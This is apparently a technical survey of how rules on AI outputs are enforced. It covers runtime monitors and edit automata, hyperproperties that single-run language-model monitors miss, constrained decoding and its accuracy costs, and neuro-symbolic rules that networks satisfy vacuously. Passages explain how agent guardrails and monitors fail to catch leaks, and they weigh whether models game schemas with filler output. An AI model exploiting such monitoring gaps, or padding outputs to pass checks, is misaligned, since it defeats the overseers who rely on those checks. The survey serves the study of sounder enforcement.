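Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), studied a stronger kind of monitor called an edit automaton, which can suppress a program's actions and insert actions of its own. In the shop, it would hold back the refund while making it appear to the assistant that the payment had gone through. It would release the refund and the ledger entry together when the entry arrived, and would not issue the refund if the entry never arrived.

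Ligatti and colleagues proved that edit automata can enforce what they call infinite renewal properties without altering runs that already comply. An endless run obeys such a rule exactly when there are infinitely many moments at which the run so far is compliant. This class includes every safety property and some non-safety properties, such as the ledger rule. The proof requires that the monitor can compute whether a finite run complies, and that doing nothing complies.

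Their method still doesn't guarantee that every accepted claim is paid. A busy shop may always have at least one claim waiting, so the rule is never fully satisfied at any point in the log, and a monitor that waited for such a point would hold everything back forever. Ligatti and colleagues make this point about a system in which programs open and close resources. An edit automaton can guarantee that everything opened is later closed if there is a single resource, but not if there are several.

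Monitors also can't simulate every action. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a program that sends an email and needs the reply before it can continue. The monitor has to let the email out to get the reply, and then it can't take the email back. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2018) therefore sorts events by whether a monitor can suppress them, insert them, do both or only observe them. In this classification, a monitor can suppress an email but not insert one, and it can insert a delay before processing a request but not remove one.

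### Rules about runs that never happened

Suppose a customer types a neighbour's email address into a shop's chat window and asks about an order. The assistant replies "I can't discuss that order" if the neighbour has one and "I can't find that order" if not. Neither reply contains the neighbour's data, and someone reading either one alone would find nothing wrong. But because the replies differ, the customer can work out whether the neighbour shops there.

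To rule this out, the owner has to compare runs. Let $\text{own}(t)$ be everything in run $t$ that belongs to the customer who is asking, including the questions and the account. For any two runs $t$ and $t'$ that the assistant could produce, the rule is

$$\text{own}(t) = \text{own}(t') \;\Longrightarrow\; \text{reply}(t) = \text{reply}(t').$$

The reply must be the same in both runs, even if other customers' records differ. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) called this kind of rule a hyperproperty. It permits or forbids the whole set of runs a system could produce, whereas an ordinary rule applies to each run separately. A limit on average response time over all runs is also a hyperproperty, because whether one slow reply is acceptable depends on the others.

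Pandey and colleagues prove that if a monitor checks one run at a time and never raises a false alarm, it will miss every breach of such a rule. For example, one run ends with "I can't find that order." An assistant that gave this reply to every question about someone else would reveal nothing, so the run alone does not break the rule and the monitor must let it pass. The same argument applies to every other run, so the monitor never flags anything.

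The argument doesn't depend on how intelligent the monitor is. Pandey and colleagues asked nine language models to screen the steps of two runs that leaked information only when combined. When the models saw one action at a time, they approved almost all of them and blocked about as many as they did in a harmless control. When they saw both runs together, they flagged the leak. None of the six agent guardrails that Pandey and colleagues surveyed in 2026 compares runs.

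Some newer enforcers track where data came from. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes one called FORGE, whose rules can trace an event back through the chain of events that led to it. Such tracking can catch a neighbour's phone number copied into a reply, but in the chat example the assistant copies nothing. An enforcer could instead block every reply once the assistant has looked at someone else's record, though it would also block replies that reveal nothing.

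An enforcer can even cause a leak. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, so its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. A restricted version that always outputs the secret produces only outputs the original could, yet it reveals the secret. Suppose the shop's assistant answers questions about neighbours' orders with a random yes or no. If the owner adds a filter that checks replies against the order database and blocks false ones, only the true answer gets through. Safety properties don't have this problem, because an enforcer that removes some of a system's runs can't make it violate one.

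A monitor can compare runs, but doing so takes a lot of memory. Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Monitoring of Hyperproperties using Prefix Trees*, explain that in principle a monitor must store every run it has observed to compare later ones with it. Their tool, RVHyper, saves memory by discarding redundant runs and storing shared beginnings only once. It can find a leak only if the runs that reveal it occur. Language models sample their replies, so two runs can differ by chance, and Pandey and colleagues show that comparisons then give only statistical evidence.

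Adopting a stricter rule that a single run can break is often easier. The owner could require one fixed sentence in reply to any question about an address that isn't the customer's own. An enforcer can check this from the reply and the login, and because the reply is fixed, neighbours' records can't influence it. Pandey and colleagues prove more generally that checking single runs is enough if the other rules already settle everything the assistant may disclose. However, the stricter rule also blocks legitimate requests. For example, a woman who asks about an order that her husband has authorised her to collect gets the same sentence as a snooping neighbour.

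### When the output is a program

Suppose the assistant writes scripts for bulk refunds, and the owner wants a checker that reads each script before it runs and decides whether it could refund more than $100 on an order. No such checker can be right about every script. Take any program Q and write a script that first runs Q and then refunds $270. The script breaks the limit exactly when Q finishes. A perfect checker could therefore tell whether any given program ever finishes, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

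Rice's theorem, which the logician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, generalises the argument to properties that depend only on the result a program gives for each input. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

The theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's text. A checker can easily tell whether a script is longer than a hundred lines or contains a direct call to the payment function. The theorem also doesn't rule out a cautious checker that accepts only scripts it can show to be safe and rejects the rest, including some harmless ones. The owner could also limit the scripts to a simple language with short, fixed loops and bounded numbers, so that a checker could in principle try every case.

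Schneider describes proof-carrying code, where whoever supplies a program also supplies a proof that it obeys the rule. The checker only has to verify the proof, which is a mechanical task, instead of finding one itself. Some safe programs will arrive without a proof, and the checker will reject them.

The owner can also check the limit while the script runs. No algorithm can predict for every script whether it will exceed the limit, but a monitor that adds up the refunds can stop any script that is about to do so. Ligatti and colleagues cite a proof that checking programs in advance can enforce exactly the properties that an algorithm can decide, while a monitor that also has the program's text can enforce those and others. For a rule about refunds that a script actually makes, Rice's theorem is therefore less of an obstacle than it first appears.

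### Where a list of outputs is enough

A string has no effect until a person or a machine acts on it. But if a machine always acts on the string in the same way, the string determines the effect, and checking the string amounts to checking the effect. This case is an exception to the claim, sometimes made by critics of formal checks, that syntax never captures meaning.

Suppose a controller sets the signal on each of two crossing roads to red, amber or green. The engineer wants the signals never to let traffic from both roads through at once. Amber still lets late vehicles through, so at least one road must have a red signal. Five of the nine combinations meet this condition. A rule that permits only those five allows every combination the engineer would accept and no others, so the gap is empty and the rule is not over-inclusive.

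The engineer must also prevent a sudden switch from green on one road to green on the other, which would endanger vehicles still in the junction. To do this, the enforcer needs the current state of the signals, a clock, and a list of permitted changes with a minimum time for each. These are all easy to supply. But if the engineer's purpose is that nobody crashes, obeying the rule is again not enough, because a driver can ignore a red light.

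The list works because a person can review and decide on every output. Each output also has a fixed effect that doesn't depend on facts the enforcer lacks. Only the controller can change the lights, so every change passes through the check. Finally, the engineer's purpose concerns the signals themselves, not how drivers respond to them. A small number of outputs helps mainly because it lets people verify the list. A much larger set also works if it falls into a few groups whose members have the same kind of effect.

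Some industrial systems come close to this. Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu (2021), in *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers*, work with the small computers that run pumps and valves, which read a finite set of sensor signals and send a finite set of commands. They generate edit automata from rules about which sequences of signals and commands are correct, and run them on separate hardware with no internet connection. They tested the design on a simulated water-treatment plant whose controllers they infected with five pieces of malware. The approach assumes nobody has tampered with the sensor signals, so it depends on a trusted source of fact, just as the lost-parcel rule does.

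Language models rarely work in a domain where every output can be listed and has a fixed effect, because most of their outputs include free text. A shop's refund call, for example, contains an order number, an amount and a reason. The owner can list every permitted amount, and the payment system will treat $60 the same way every time. The reason field accepts any sentence, and its effect depends on who reads it. A bookkeeper may only file it, but a warehouse clerk who reads "send a replacement as well" may ship one.

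## Grammars and schemas for language models

Constrained decoding restricts a language model to permitted outputs as it generates each token (a word or part of one). The programs that use the output usually expect JSON, a text format made of named fields. A schema specifies which fields a JSON object must contain and what values each may hold. Researchers ran many experiments in 2026, mostly with small models, and disagreed about whether constrained decoding makes answers worse.

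### From schema to output

Suppose the shop's assistant has to fill in a field called damaged_in_transit with "yes" or "no", and the shop refunds the customer on a "yes". The enforcer works as follows:

1. Before the model starts writing, a compiler turns the schema into an automaton, a set of states joined by arrows that carry tokens as labels. One state is the start, and some are accepting, which means that the output may end there. A string is legal if its tokens trace a path from the start to an accepting state.
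2. At each step, the enforcer looks up which tokens can follow the text so far and still lead to a legal output. At the start of the value, these are "yes" and "no".
3. It masks every other token by setting its probability to zero.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to one again. This is called renormalising.
5. It picks a token, either at random according to these probabilities or always the most probable one (greedy decoding), and follows the matching arrow to the next state. Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the output is complete.

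Let $p(v \mid h)$ be the model's probability for token $v$ after the text $h$, and $V(h)$ the set of legal next tokens. The enforcer gives each legal token the probability

$$q(v \mid h) = \frac{p(v \mid h)}{Z(h)}, \qquad Z(h) = \sum_{u \in V(h)} p(u \mid h),$$

where $Z(h)$ is the share of the model's probability that survives the mask.

*Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) used an existing parser to find the legal tokens at each step. The method needs the model's token probabilities, which OpenAI's service did not provide at the time. OpenAI now offers structured output itself. An automaton with finitely many states can't track brackets nested to arbitrary depth, so some tools use richer grammars that can. Neither kind has to be slow. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) measured 4 to 8 milliseconds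 to compile a schema with XGrammar, a grammar-based tool, and an average of two to five seconds with Outlines, which builds automata.

### Forced choice

A customer's email leaves it unclear when a lamp broke. Without the mask, the model would answer "unknown" with probability 70%, "yes" with 20% and "no" with 10%. The mask removes "unknown", and renormalising raises "yes" to 20/30 and "no" to 10/30, so the assistant answers "yes" 67% of the time. With greedy decoding it always answers "yes". The payment system receives the same string it would get from a model that was 99% sure.

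The mask's effect on accuracy depends on which answer is right. If the courier broke the lamp, the mask raises the chance of the right answer from 20% to 67%. If the evidence doesn't show whether the courier broke it, the right answer is "unknown", and the mask lowers the chance of that answer from 70% to zero.

A schema can also remove an option that its author never considered. *Repair, Not Improvement* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment by Li, Zhang and Lv in which a JSON schema stopped every open-weight model they tested from calling tools at all. The models begin a tool call with an angle bracket, and the automaton compiled from the schema did not allow one in any state.

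### Local renormalisation

Masking can also distort the choice between two legal outputs, because it renormalises probabilities one token at a time. Suppose that only the strings AB and CD are legal. The model gives A probability 0.9 as the first token and C 0.1. It then gives B probability 0.01 after A, and D probability 0.9 after C. Without the mask, the model would produce CD ten times as often as AB (0.09 against 0.009), but with the mask it produces AB 90% of the time.

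Suppose a grammar allows only the strings AB and CD. A language model gives A a probability of 0.9 and C a probability of 0.1 as the first token, then gives B a probability of 0.01 after A and D a probability of 0.9 after C. Both A and C can begin a legal string, so masking illegal tokens doesn't change the first step. After A, only B is legal, so the mask raises its probability from 0.01 to 1. Masking therefore produces AB 90% of the time. But the unmasked model's probability is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for AB and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for CD, so conditioning its whole distribution on legality would produce CD with probability 0.09/0.099, or 91%.

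In the shop, A might be "damaged", B "in transit", C "wrong" and D "item". The model's most probable text is "damaged by customer", which the owner left off the list. After "damaged", the only legal continuation is "in transit", so the shop pays for a lamp that the customer dropped. Conditioning on legality would usually produce "wrong item", which is also false. Better sampling corrects the distortion, but it can't produce a true value that isn't on the list.

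In general, masking gives a legal string $y$ the probability

$$Q(y) = \frac{P(y)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_T},$$

where $P(y)$ is the model's own probability and $Z_t$ the share that survives the mask at step $t$. For AB this is 0.009/(1 × 0.01) = 0.9. As *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) points out, the divisor differs from string to string, so masking reweights even the valid ones. *AdapTrack* (2025) states the alternative target: any two legal strings should keep the ratio of probabilities that the model gave them.

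The distortion can be large even when the model has no preference among strings. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives the example of five-digit binary strings in which a string that starts with 0 may continue only with 0. There are 17 legal strings, so the model should produce each with probability 1/17. With masking, it produces 00000 half the time, because it picks 0 as the first digit half the time and must then continue with 0s. To avoid this, the enforcer would need to know the total probability of all legal ways to finish each partial string, which *GrammarRL* (2026) calls generally impractical to compute.

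### Wrong answer, valid schema

*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) provides the clearest measurements. Three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters each attempted 1,000 short problems in arithmetic, logic and similar tasks. In one mode the prompt only asked for JSON, and in another the decoder enforced it. Enforcement raised the share of outputs that fitted the schema from 61.5% to 100%, but accuracy fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. The share of outputs that fitted the schema but gave a wrong answer rose from 49.5% to 88.9%.

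In a second test, a model with 1.5 billion parameters had to book 200 calendar meetings. Every output fitted the schema whether or not the decoder enforced it, but the share of correct bookings fell from 91.5% to 48.0% with enforcement. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations. For example, a request for a 30-minute meeting became a 180-minute booking, which still fitted the schema.

Chavan got more favourable results with five models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks. Constrained decoding brought all five to full schema validity and usually improved the content. For instance, two models had written the prices on a receipt as text instead of numbers, and constrained decoding fixed this completely. Other failures remained. In one task the model had to search the web and then send an email, but the smallest model only ever made the search call, which passed because the schema required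 at least one call. Another model made both calls but filled the body of the email with "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

Enforcing a schema can make tool calls much more accurate and still leave many of them wrong. In *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*, Dang and Ermon (2026) worked with models that fill in many positions of a text at once. Masking each position separately fails for these models. If ".1" and "1." are both legal numbers, "." is allowed in both positions, so the model can still produce "..". Their method samples whole legal strings at every step. On a benchmark of function calls, it raised one model's accuracy from 63.9% to 71.5%, so over a quarter of the calls fitted the schema but were still wrong.

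Renaming a field in a schema can also change a model's answers, even if the schema's structure stays the same. The model reads each field name before it writes the value, so the name acts as an instruction. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (Le, 2026) tested seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on school-level maths problems, with the working written in a field called "steps". Le then renamed the field to a full sentence telling the model to solve the problem step by step. Accuracy rose by 7.8 points for Qwen2.5-7B and fell by 12.1 points for Llama-3.2-3B. On harder problems, most effects were too small to distinguish from chance. For one model, the direction of the effect depended on the decoding method, with a gain of 6.4 points under greedy decoding and a loss of 13.4 under random sampling.

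### Why the studies disagree

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, were much more positive. They tested eleven models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, mostly on maths and word puzzles, and found that masking consistently matched or improved accuracy compared with no masking under the same prompt and required format.

Nguyen and colleagues also prove that, after a fixed piece of reasoning, masking never lowers the probability of the correct answer if that answer is legal. The same holds for every legal string, including wrong answers, because none of the $Z_t$ in the formula for $Q(y)$ exceeds 1. Under greedy decoding, masking leaves an already legal output unchanged, because its tokens remain the most probable at each step.

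Masking can't lower accuracy if the prompt stays the same and the scorer gives credit only to outputs that the grammar accepts. Much of the disagreement comes from studies that don't meet the second condition. Ray reports accuracy under both kinds of scoring, which shows how much the scoring matters.

| Task | Right answer, even in malformed JSON: prompt only → enforced | Right answer in usable output: prompt only → enforced |
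|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 32.2% → 5.3% | 3.3% → 5.3% |
| Boolean logic | 36.8% → 33.3% | 27.2% → 33.3% |
| Object tracking | 29.0% → 16.5% | 29.0% → 16.5% |
| All five task types | 19.7% → 11.0% | 12.0% → 11.0% |

In arithmetic, enforcing the format eliminates most of the right answers if they count anywhere in the output, but slightly increases them if they count only in JSON that a program can use. Without enforcement, the model often had the right number but put it in unusable JSON. The first measure suits a developer who can extract the answer from messy text, and the second suits one whose software reads the JSON directly.

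The strict measure can also overstate the benefit of masking. Nguyen and colleagues report that Gemma 2 9B scored 0% on school-level maths when prompted for JSON and 86.7% when the decoder enforced it. Only 0.2% of its outputs parsed without enforcement. Across their models, common causes of parsing failures were text before the JSON and code-block markers, which a few lines of software could remove.

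Some of the gains came from information the researchers built into the constraint. In one task, models had to join the last letters of four names. Llama 3 8B's accuracy was 53.6% with only the format enforced and 71.0% when the answer also had to be exactly four letters long. Another model worked out the letters o, y, a and a but then wrote "oya"; with the length rule, it wrote the correct "oyaa". This is a legitimate use of a rule, but it works only when the rule's author already knows something true about the answer.

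Scoring doesn't fully explain the loss of accuracy. In Ray's object-tracking task, 98.7% of outputs were valid without enforcement, yet accuracy fell by 12.5 points. The contrast was even greater in the calendar test. Masking alone couldn't have caused these results if the grammar accepted everything that the validator accepted. The compiled grammar may have been narrower, for example by fixing the field order or spacing. The software that ran the models may also have mattered, since one model's accuracy differed between two decoding engines.

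*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested the same situation on function calls with several model families. The Llama and Mistral models already produced perfectly valid calls, and adding the schema changed their accuracy by 0.0 points. This is the result expected from the argument above, so the 43.5-point loss in the calendar test is probably specific to one combination of software, schema and model rather than typical of masking.

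The remaining dispute is about the baseline. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separated the accuracy lost by asking for a format from the accuracy lost by enforcing it. For six open-weight models on maths, science and logic problems, asking for a format reduced accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it by masking reduced accuracy by a further 1.6. They recovered answers from outputs that failed to parse, so part of the 1.6 may be right answers that the grammar excluded. Three newer commercial models lost almost no accuracy when asked for a format, but one of them, GPT-5.4 nano, lost 59.4 points on maths when its provider enforced XML.

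Any accuracy lost by asking for JSON matters to developers who could use plain text instead. For those who need JSON anyway, the relevant comparison is the one in Nguyen and colleagues. But accuracy alone doesn't measure what happens to the wrong answers. Masking moves probability from illegal strings to legal ones, whether right or wrong, so some errors that a parser would have rejected now pass. In the bottom row of the table, the accuracy of usable output hardly changed, while valid wrong answers rose by 39 points.

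### Error or gaming

Most of these failures are errors rather than gaming. None of the experiments rewarded a model for getting past a schema, and making a meeting six times too long serves no plausible goal. In the forced choice, the enforcer removed the answer the model favoured. The email body "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." looks more like gaming, because the scorer checked only that the field was present, but the model was not trained on that scorer and had no information about it.

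Output that resembles evasion can come from the mask. Nguyen and colleagues asked models whether film reviews were positive or negative, then banned those two words and allowed ten others, such as "Enjoyable" and "Disappointing". Qwen3.5-4B still conveyed the right verdict 85.8% of the time, compared with 94.6% without the ban. They consider this promising for filtering prohibited words. But the ban would fail an owner who wanted to keep the verdict secret, even though the model used only words the mask allowed.

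Gaming becomes more plausible when developers train a model with the grammar applied. In *GrammarRL*, the model generates constrained outputs and is trained on the reward each one earns, with a penalty for drifting from the original model. A reward for valid JSON would not favour any output over another, because every output is valid. A reward for the number of completed fields would favour filler like the empty email. If filler became more common during such training, but not in a copy of the model rewarded for correct content, that would be evidence that the model had learned to produce it.

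Evidence that a model chose the wrong value would have to rule out more explanations. The correct value would have to be legal, and the model would have to identify it in its free reasoning and then write a different legal value that scored better. Its answer would also have to switch when researchers swapped which value earned the reward, much as Choi and colleagues swapped the tax rates.

### "Unknown", optional fields and reasoning first

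Adding "unknown" to the permitted values fixes the yes/no example, because the mask then removes nothing and the model answers "unknown" 70% of the time. Such an option helps less when the model would express doubt some other way. Lee tested this with a list of ten tool names plus "None", using Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters in English and Korean. Each of 200 user requests appeared twice, once with a suitable tool on the list and once without.

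Compared with free generation, constrained decoding improved the choice of tool in all six combinations of model and language. In four of them, it made the models worse at declining to use a tool, although the grammar always allowed "None". The largest drop was for the smallest model in English, where correct refusals fell from 65.0% to 35.5%. Lee's scorer accepted a refusal within a longer answer as long as no tool name came before it, but the grammar allowed a refusal only as the bare word "None". A model that would have begun with an explanation had to choose a tool or "None" instead, and often chose a tool.

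Lee also tested free generation that stopped at the end of the first line, which separates the effect of the mask from that of a shorter answer. For the smallest model in Korean, stopping early lowered correct refusals by 20.0 points, and adding the mask raised them by 19.5. Most of this gain came from making answers readable, since 545 of the 698 refusals that the mask turned from wrong to right had contained no readable answer before.

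If a schema requires an order number that the customer never gave, the model has to invent something. Making the field optional, or allowing an explicit "not given", means it no longer has to, but also lets the model omit a number the customer did give. Chavan's missing email call shows this risk, since the schema permitted a list with only one call. Le lists optional fields among the design choices still to be tested, and none of the experiments described here isolates their effect.

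Better evidence supports letting the model reason in plain text first and applying the schema only to its final answer. In Ray's small test of four models, 40.7% of answers were correct with this method, compared with 26.8% when the decoder enforced an answer-only schema from the start. Nguyen and colleagues found a much larger effect on the last-letter task with Llama 3 8B, which scored 2.0% when it had to reason inside a JSON field and 71.0% when it reasoned freely first. However, Qwen3-8B did slightly better inside JSON, at 79.6% compared with 76.4%.

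In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, switching from free to constrained text within one response added fewer than 15 tokens, while a second call to reformat the answer nearly doubled the number of tokens. But the second call can protect the quality of writing. Lee and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B's quality score fell by 6.8 points when it was asked to write in LaTeX, a typesetting format, but by only 0.5 points when it wrote freely and converted the text afterwards.

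Free reasoning doesn't add to the list of allowed answers. The assistant may explain correctly that nobody can tell when the lamp broke, but a yes/no field still makes it answer "yes" or "no". A person reading the log could see that the answer doesn't match the explanation, but the payment system reads only the field.

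## Logical rules inside neural networks: empty satisfaction and wrong concepts

Some neural networks mask combinations of predictions the way constrained decoding masks tokens. Their designers write a logical rule linking the predictions, and a final layer rules out every combination that breaks it. Other designers use the rule only to penalize violations during training. Researchers call both designs neuro-symbolic because they join neural networks to symbolic logic.

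In either design, a network can satisfy a rule of the form "if P then Q" without learning anything about Q. The rule fails only when P is true and Q is false, so the network can satisfy it by making P false. This is called vacuous satisfaction, and it also affects the specifications engineers write for programs.

Suppose the shop trains a network on photographs of returned lamps to estimate the probability $p$ that each lamp is broken (P) and the probability $q$ that a person should inspect the claim (Q). The owner adds the rule "if the lamp is broken, a person should inspect the claim", hoping that more broken lamps will reach a person. But the network can also satisfy the rule by classifying lamps as intact.

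### Turning the rule into a loss

If the network treats the two questions as independent, it breaks the rule with probability $p(1-q)$. Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how badly the network is doing, through many small adjustments. A common loss for a rule is the negative logarithm of the probability that the rule holds:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\bigl(1 - p(1-q)\bigr).$$

The loss is zero when the rule is certain to hold and grows without limit as a violation becomes certain. It is the simplest case of Semantic Loss, a method from 2018. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form as the negative logarithm of the summed probabilities of all combinations that satisfy the rules.

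The derivatives show how strongly training pushes on each probability:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial p} = \frac{1-q}{1-p(1-q)}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial q} = \frac{-p}{1-p(1-q)}.$$

Training can lower the loss by reducing $p$ or by raising $q$. The derivative with respect to $p$ is $(1-q)/p$ times as large in magnitude as the derivative with respect to $q$, so the push on $p$ is stronger whenever $p + q$ is less than 1. At $p = 0.3$ and $q = 0.1$, the derivatives are 1.23 and −0.41, so training pushes three times as hard toward calling the lamp intact as toward sending the claim to a person.

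If training moved the two probabilities in proportion to these derivatives, $p^2 - (1-q)^2$ would stay constant. Starting from 0.3 and 0.1, $p$ would reach zero when $q$ had risen only to 0.15. Real networks usually adjust raw scores, which another function converts into probabilities between 0 and 1. With the most common function, the ratio of the two pushes becomes $(1-p)/q$, or seven to one in this example.

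If the network already gives P a high probability, the push on $q$ can be stronger than the push on $p$. At $p = 0.95$ and $q = 0.1$, it is slightly stronger. The network can therefore learn about inspections from the rule, but only if something else, usually a set of labelled photographs, keeps it from classifying broken lamps as intact.

### Deleting the violating case

A hard layer assigns zero probability to the one combination of P and Q that breaks the rule and divides the probabilities of the other three by their sum, which is 0.73 here.

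| Combination | Before the layer | After the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Broken, inspect | 3% | 4.1% |
| Broken, don't inspect | 27% | 0% |
| Intact, inspect | 7% | 9.6% |
| Intact, don't inspect | 63% | 86.3% |

The rule now always holds, and 96% of the time it holds because P is false. That is harmless if the lamp is intact, but if the lamp is broken, the layer has made matters worse by cutting the probability of "broken" from 30% to 4%. The probability of an inspection has risen only from 10% to 14%.

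The layer makes "broken, inspect" more probable than "intact" only if $pq > 1-p$, which means $p$ must exceed $1/(1+q)$. With $q = 0.1$, the network has to assign a probability of at least 91% to the lamp being broken before the rule mostly leads to an inspection.

With a hard layer, the network also learns only from its labelled examples, not from the rule. The layer makes the rule hold with probability 1 whatever $p$ and $q$ are, so the rule's loss is always zero and has no slope.

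The owner can prevent this by taking P from a source other than the network. If a warehouse clerk records that the lamp is broken, the network can't change that entry, and the layer can satisfy the rule only by ordering an inspection. The guarantee then depends on the clerk's record, just as the lost-parcel rule depended on the courier's record.

### The missing sixes

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, tested whether a rule can teach a network something that its labels leave out. They removed the label from every image of a 6 in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In place of the labels they supplied the rule "if P, then Q", where P is "the image looks like a 9 when turned upside down" and Q is "the original image is a 6".

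The five rival methods all recognised 0% of the sixes. Semantic Loss still met the rule on 97.0% of them, because its network had learned not to classify the turned image as a 9. A network trained without the rule also recognised none of the sixes, but met the rule on 27.4% of them. All of the rivals' gains in compliance above that level came from not classifying the turned image as a 9.

The overall scores barely reflect this, because sixes are about a tenth of the images and a network can miss them all and still score close to 90%. Semantic Loss raised compliance by 70 points but lowered overall accuracy from 89.4% to 85.5%. Judging by compliance alone would favor it over a network that read the digits better.

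Compliance also rose while accuracy fell in a task where a network predicted the shortest distances between 15 connected points. The rules were that a distance is the same in both directions and that a detour is never shorter than the direct distance. A network that predicted the same distance for every pair of points would satisfy both. DL2, a method that adds the rules to the loss, raised compliance from 43.9% to 65.3%, but the network's mean squared error rose from 8.9 to 14.2.

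Li and colleagues' own method recognised 97.7% of the sixes and met the rule on 98.9%. It rewrites "if P then Q" as "not P, or Q" and gives each half a penalty, $p$ for "not P" and $1-q$ for "Q". The loss uses a weighted average of the two penalties. The weights start equal, and training adjusts them along with the network, so the loss comes to depend mostly on the half with the lower penalty. According to Li and colleagues, the network learns in this way how each image satisfies the rule, whereas Semantic Loss treats all ways of satisfying it alike.

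The weights alone don't favour Q. At $p = 0.3$ and $q = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.3 for "not P" and 0.9 for "Q", so the weight would shift towards "not P". The method probably relies on the labelled nines, which train the network to give a high $p$ to anything shaped like a 9 and so raise the penalty for "not P".

### A result that did not repeat

In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) repeated the experiment with more systems, including their own new one, which encodes rules as a matrix. In their comparison, Li and colleagues' method recognised no sixes either.

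| Method | 9 ruled out, Li and colleagues | Sixes recognised, Li and colleagues | 9 ruled out, Takemura and Inoue | Sixes recognised, Takemura and Inoue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 27.4% | 0% | 33.0% | 0% |
| Semantic Loss | 97.0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| DeepProbLog | 78.0% | 0% | 93.7% | 0% |
| Li and colleagues' method | 49.7% | 97.7% | 96.9% | 0% |
| DeepStochLog | not tested | not tested | 35.0% | 97.7% |
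| Takemura and Inoue's method | not tested | not tested | 77.7% | 92.3% |

The failure of Semantic Loss is the better-established result, since two teams found it independently. In the second study, the network trained with Semantic Loss had an overall accuracy 12 points lower than the network without the rule. Nines make up about a tenth of the images, so it may also have stopped recognising ordinary nines.

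Takemura and Inoue do not explain why Li and colleagues' method did so much worse than in the original study, but the training was very different. Li and colleagues trained for 60 passes through the data in batches of 128 images, while the 2026 comparison used 5 passes through 10,000 examples in batches of 32. If the original study used all 60,000 MNIST training images, its network received about 28,000 adjustments and the later one fewer than 1,600. The method's weights may need the longer training to settle.

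The mix of data may also matter. Takemura and Inoue combined every labelled digit with an unlabelled 6 and its upside-down copy, which may have strengthened the rule relative to the labels. Running the same code for 60 passes on the 2026 data would help separate these explanations. So far, the results show that the method can work under one training schedule (97.7%) but doesn't work under every reasonable one (0%).

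Takemura and Inoue credit their result to a design in which each network output represents one logical statement and takes a value close to true or false. The design can't be the whole explanation, because NeurASP, which has a similar design, recognised no sixes. They concede that the design also needs a suitable training method.

Their loss may also have helped. For this rule, their formulas measure the violation as $\max(0, p-q)$, as long as a helper variable stays false. The pushes on $p$ and $q$ are then equal, whereas Semantic Loss pushes three times as hard on $p$ when $p = 0.3$ and $q = 0.1$. On the raw scores, this reduces the advantage of denying P from seven to one to about 2.3 to one. The method did less well when they withheld the label "9" instead, recognising 65.6% of the nines compared with DeepStochLog's 96.2%.

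Classifiers this small don't plausibly have intent. Training leads them to satisfy the rule vacuously because doing so lowers the loss, and they have no information about why anyone wanted the rule.

### Right sums from the wrong digits

A network can also use a rule fully and still misidentify the concepts the rule applies to. In many neuro-symbolic systems, a neural network identifies concepts in an image, such as digits, and a reasoning layer applies a rule to them to produce a label, such as their sum. Developers usually supply only the labels, because naming the concepts in every image is expensive.

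Takemura and Inoue used a restricted version of digit addition. The network sees two images and learns from the sum alone, but the training data contain only four sums: 0+0=0, 0+1=1, 2+3=5 and 2+4=6. Let $r(d)$ be the digit that the network reads when it sees an image of $d$. The sum 0+0=0 forces $r(0) = 0$, and 0+1=1 then forces $r(1) = 1$. The other two sums require

$$r(2) + r(3) = 5, \qquad r(2) + r(4) = 6.$$

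If $r(2) = t$, then $r(3) = 5 - t$ and $r(4) = 6 - t$. If the network may answer only with the digits 0 to 4, $t$ can be 2, 3 or 4.

| Image of 2 read as | Image of 3 read as | Image of 4 read as | Sum for 2+3 | Sum for 2+4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 2+3 = 5 | 2+4 = 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 3+2 = 5 | 3+3 = 6 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 4+1 = 5 | 4+2 = 6 |

All three readings get every training sum right, so the training data doesn't favour the correct one. If the network may answer with any digit from 0 to 9, six readings fit the training sums.

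Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, call the wrong readings reasoning shortcuts. They define one as a way of assigning concepts that fits the training labels as well as possible but doesn't match the true concepts. More examples of the same kind don't help, because a shortcut already fits them perfectly.

Adding the sum 0+2=2 removes the ambiguity. Since $r(0) = 0$, the new sum forces $r(2) = 2$, and then $r(3) = 3$ and $r(4) = 4$. Every system given this sum had enough information to find the correct reading, but only some found it. The table shows the share of test digits from 0 to 4 that each system read correctly.

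| System | Four sums | 0+2=2 added | 0+3=3 and 0+4=4 also added |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurASP, digit pairs listed | 41.1% | 97.4% | 99.3% |
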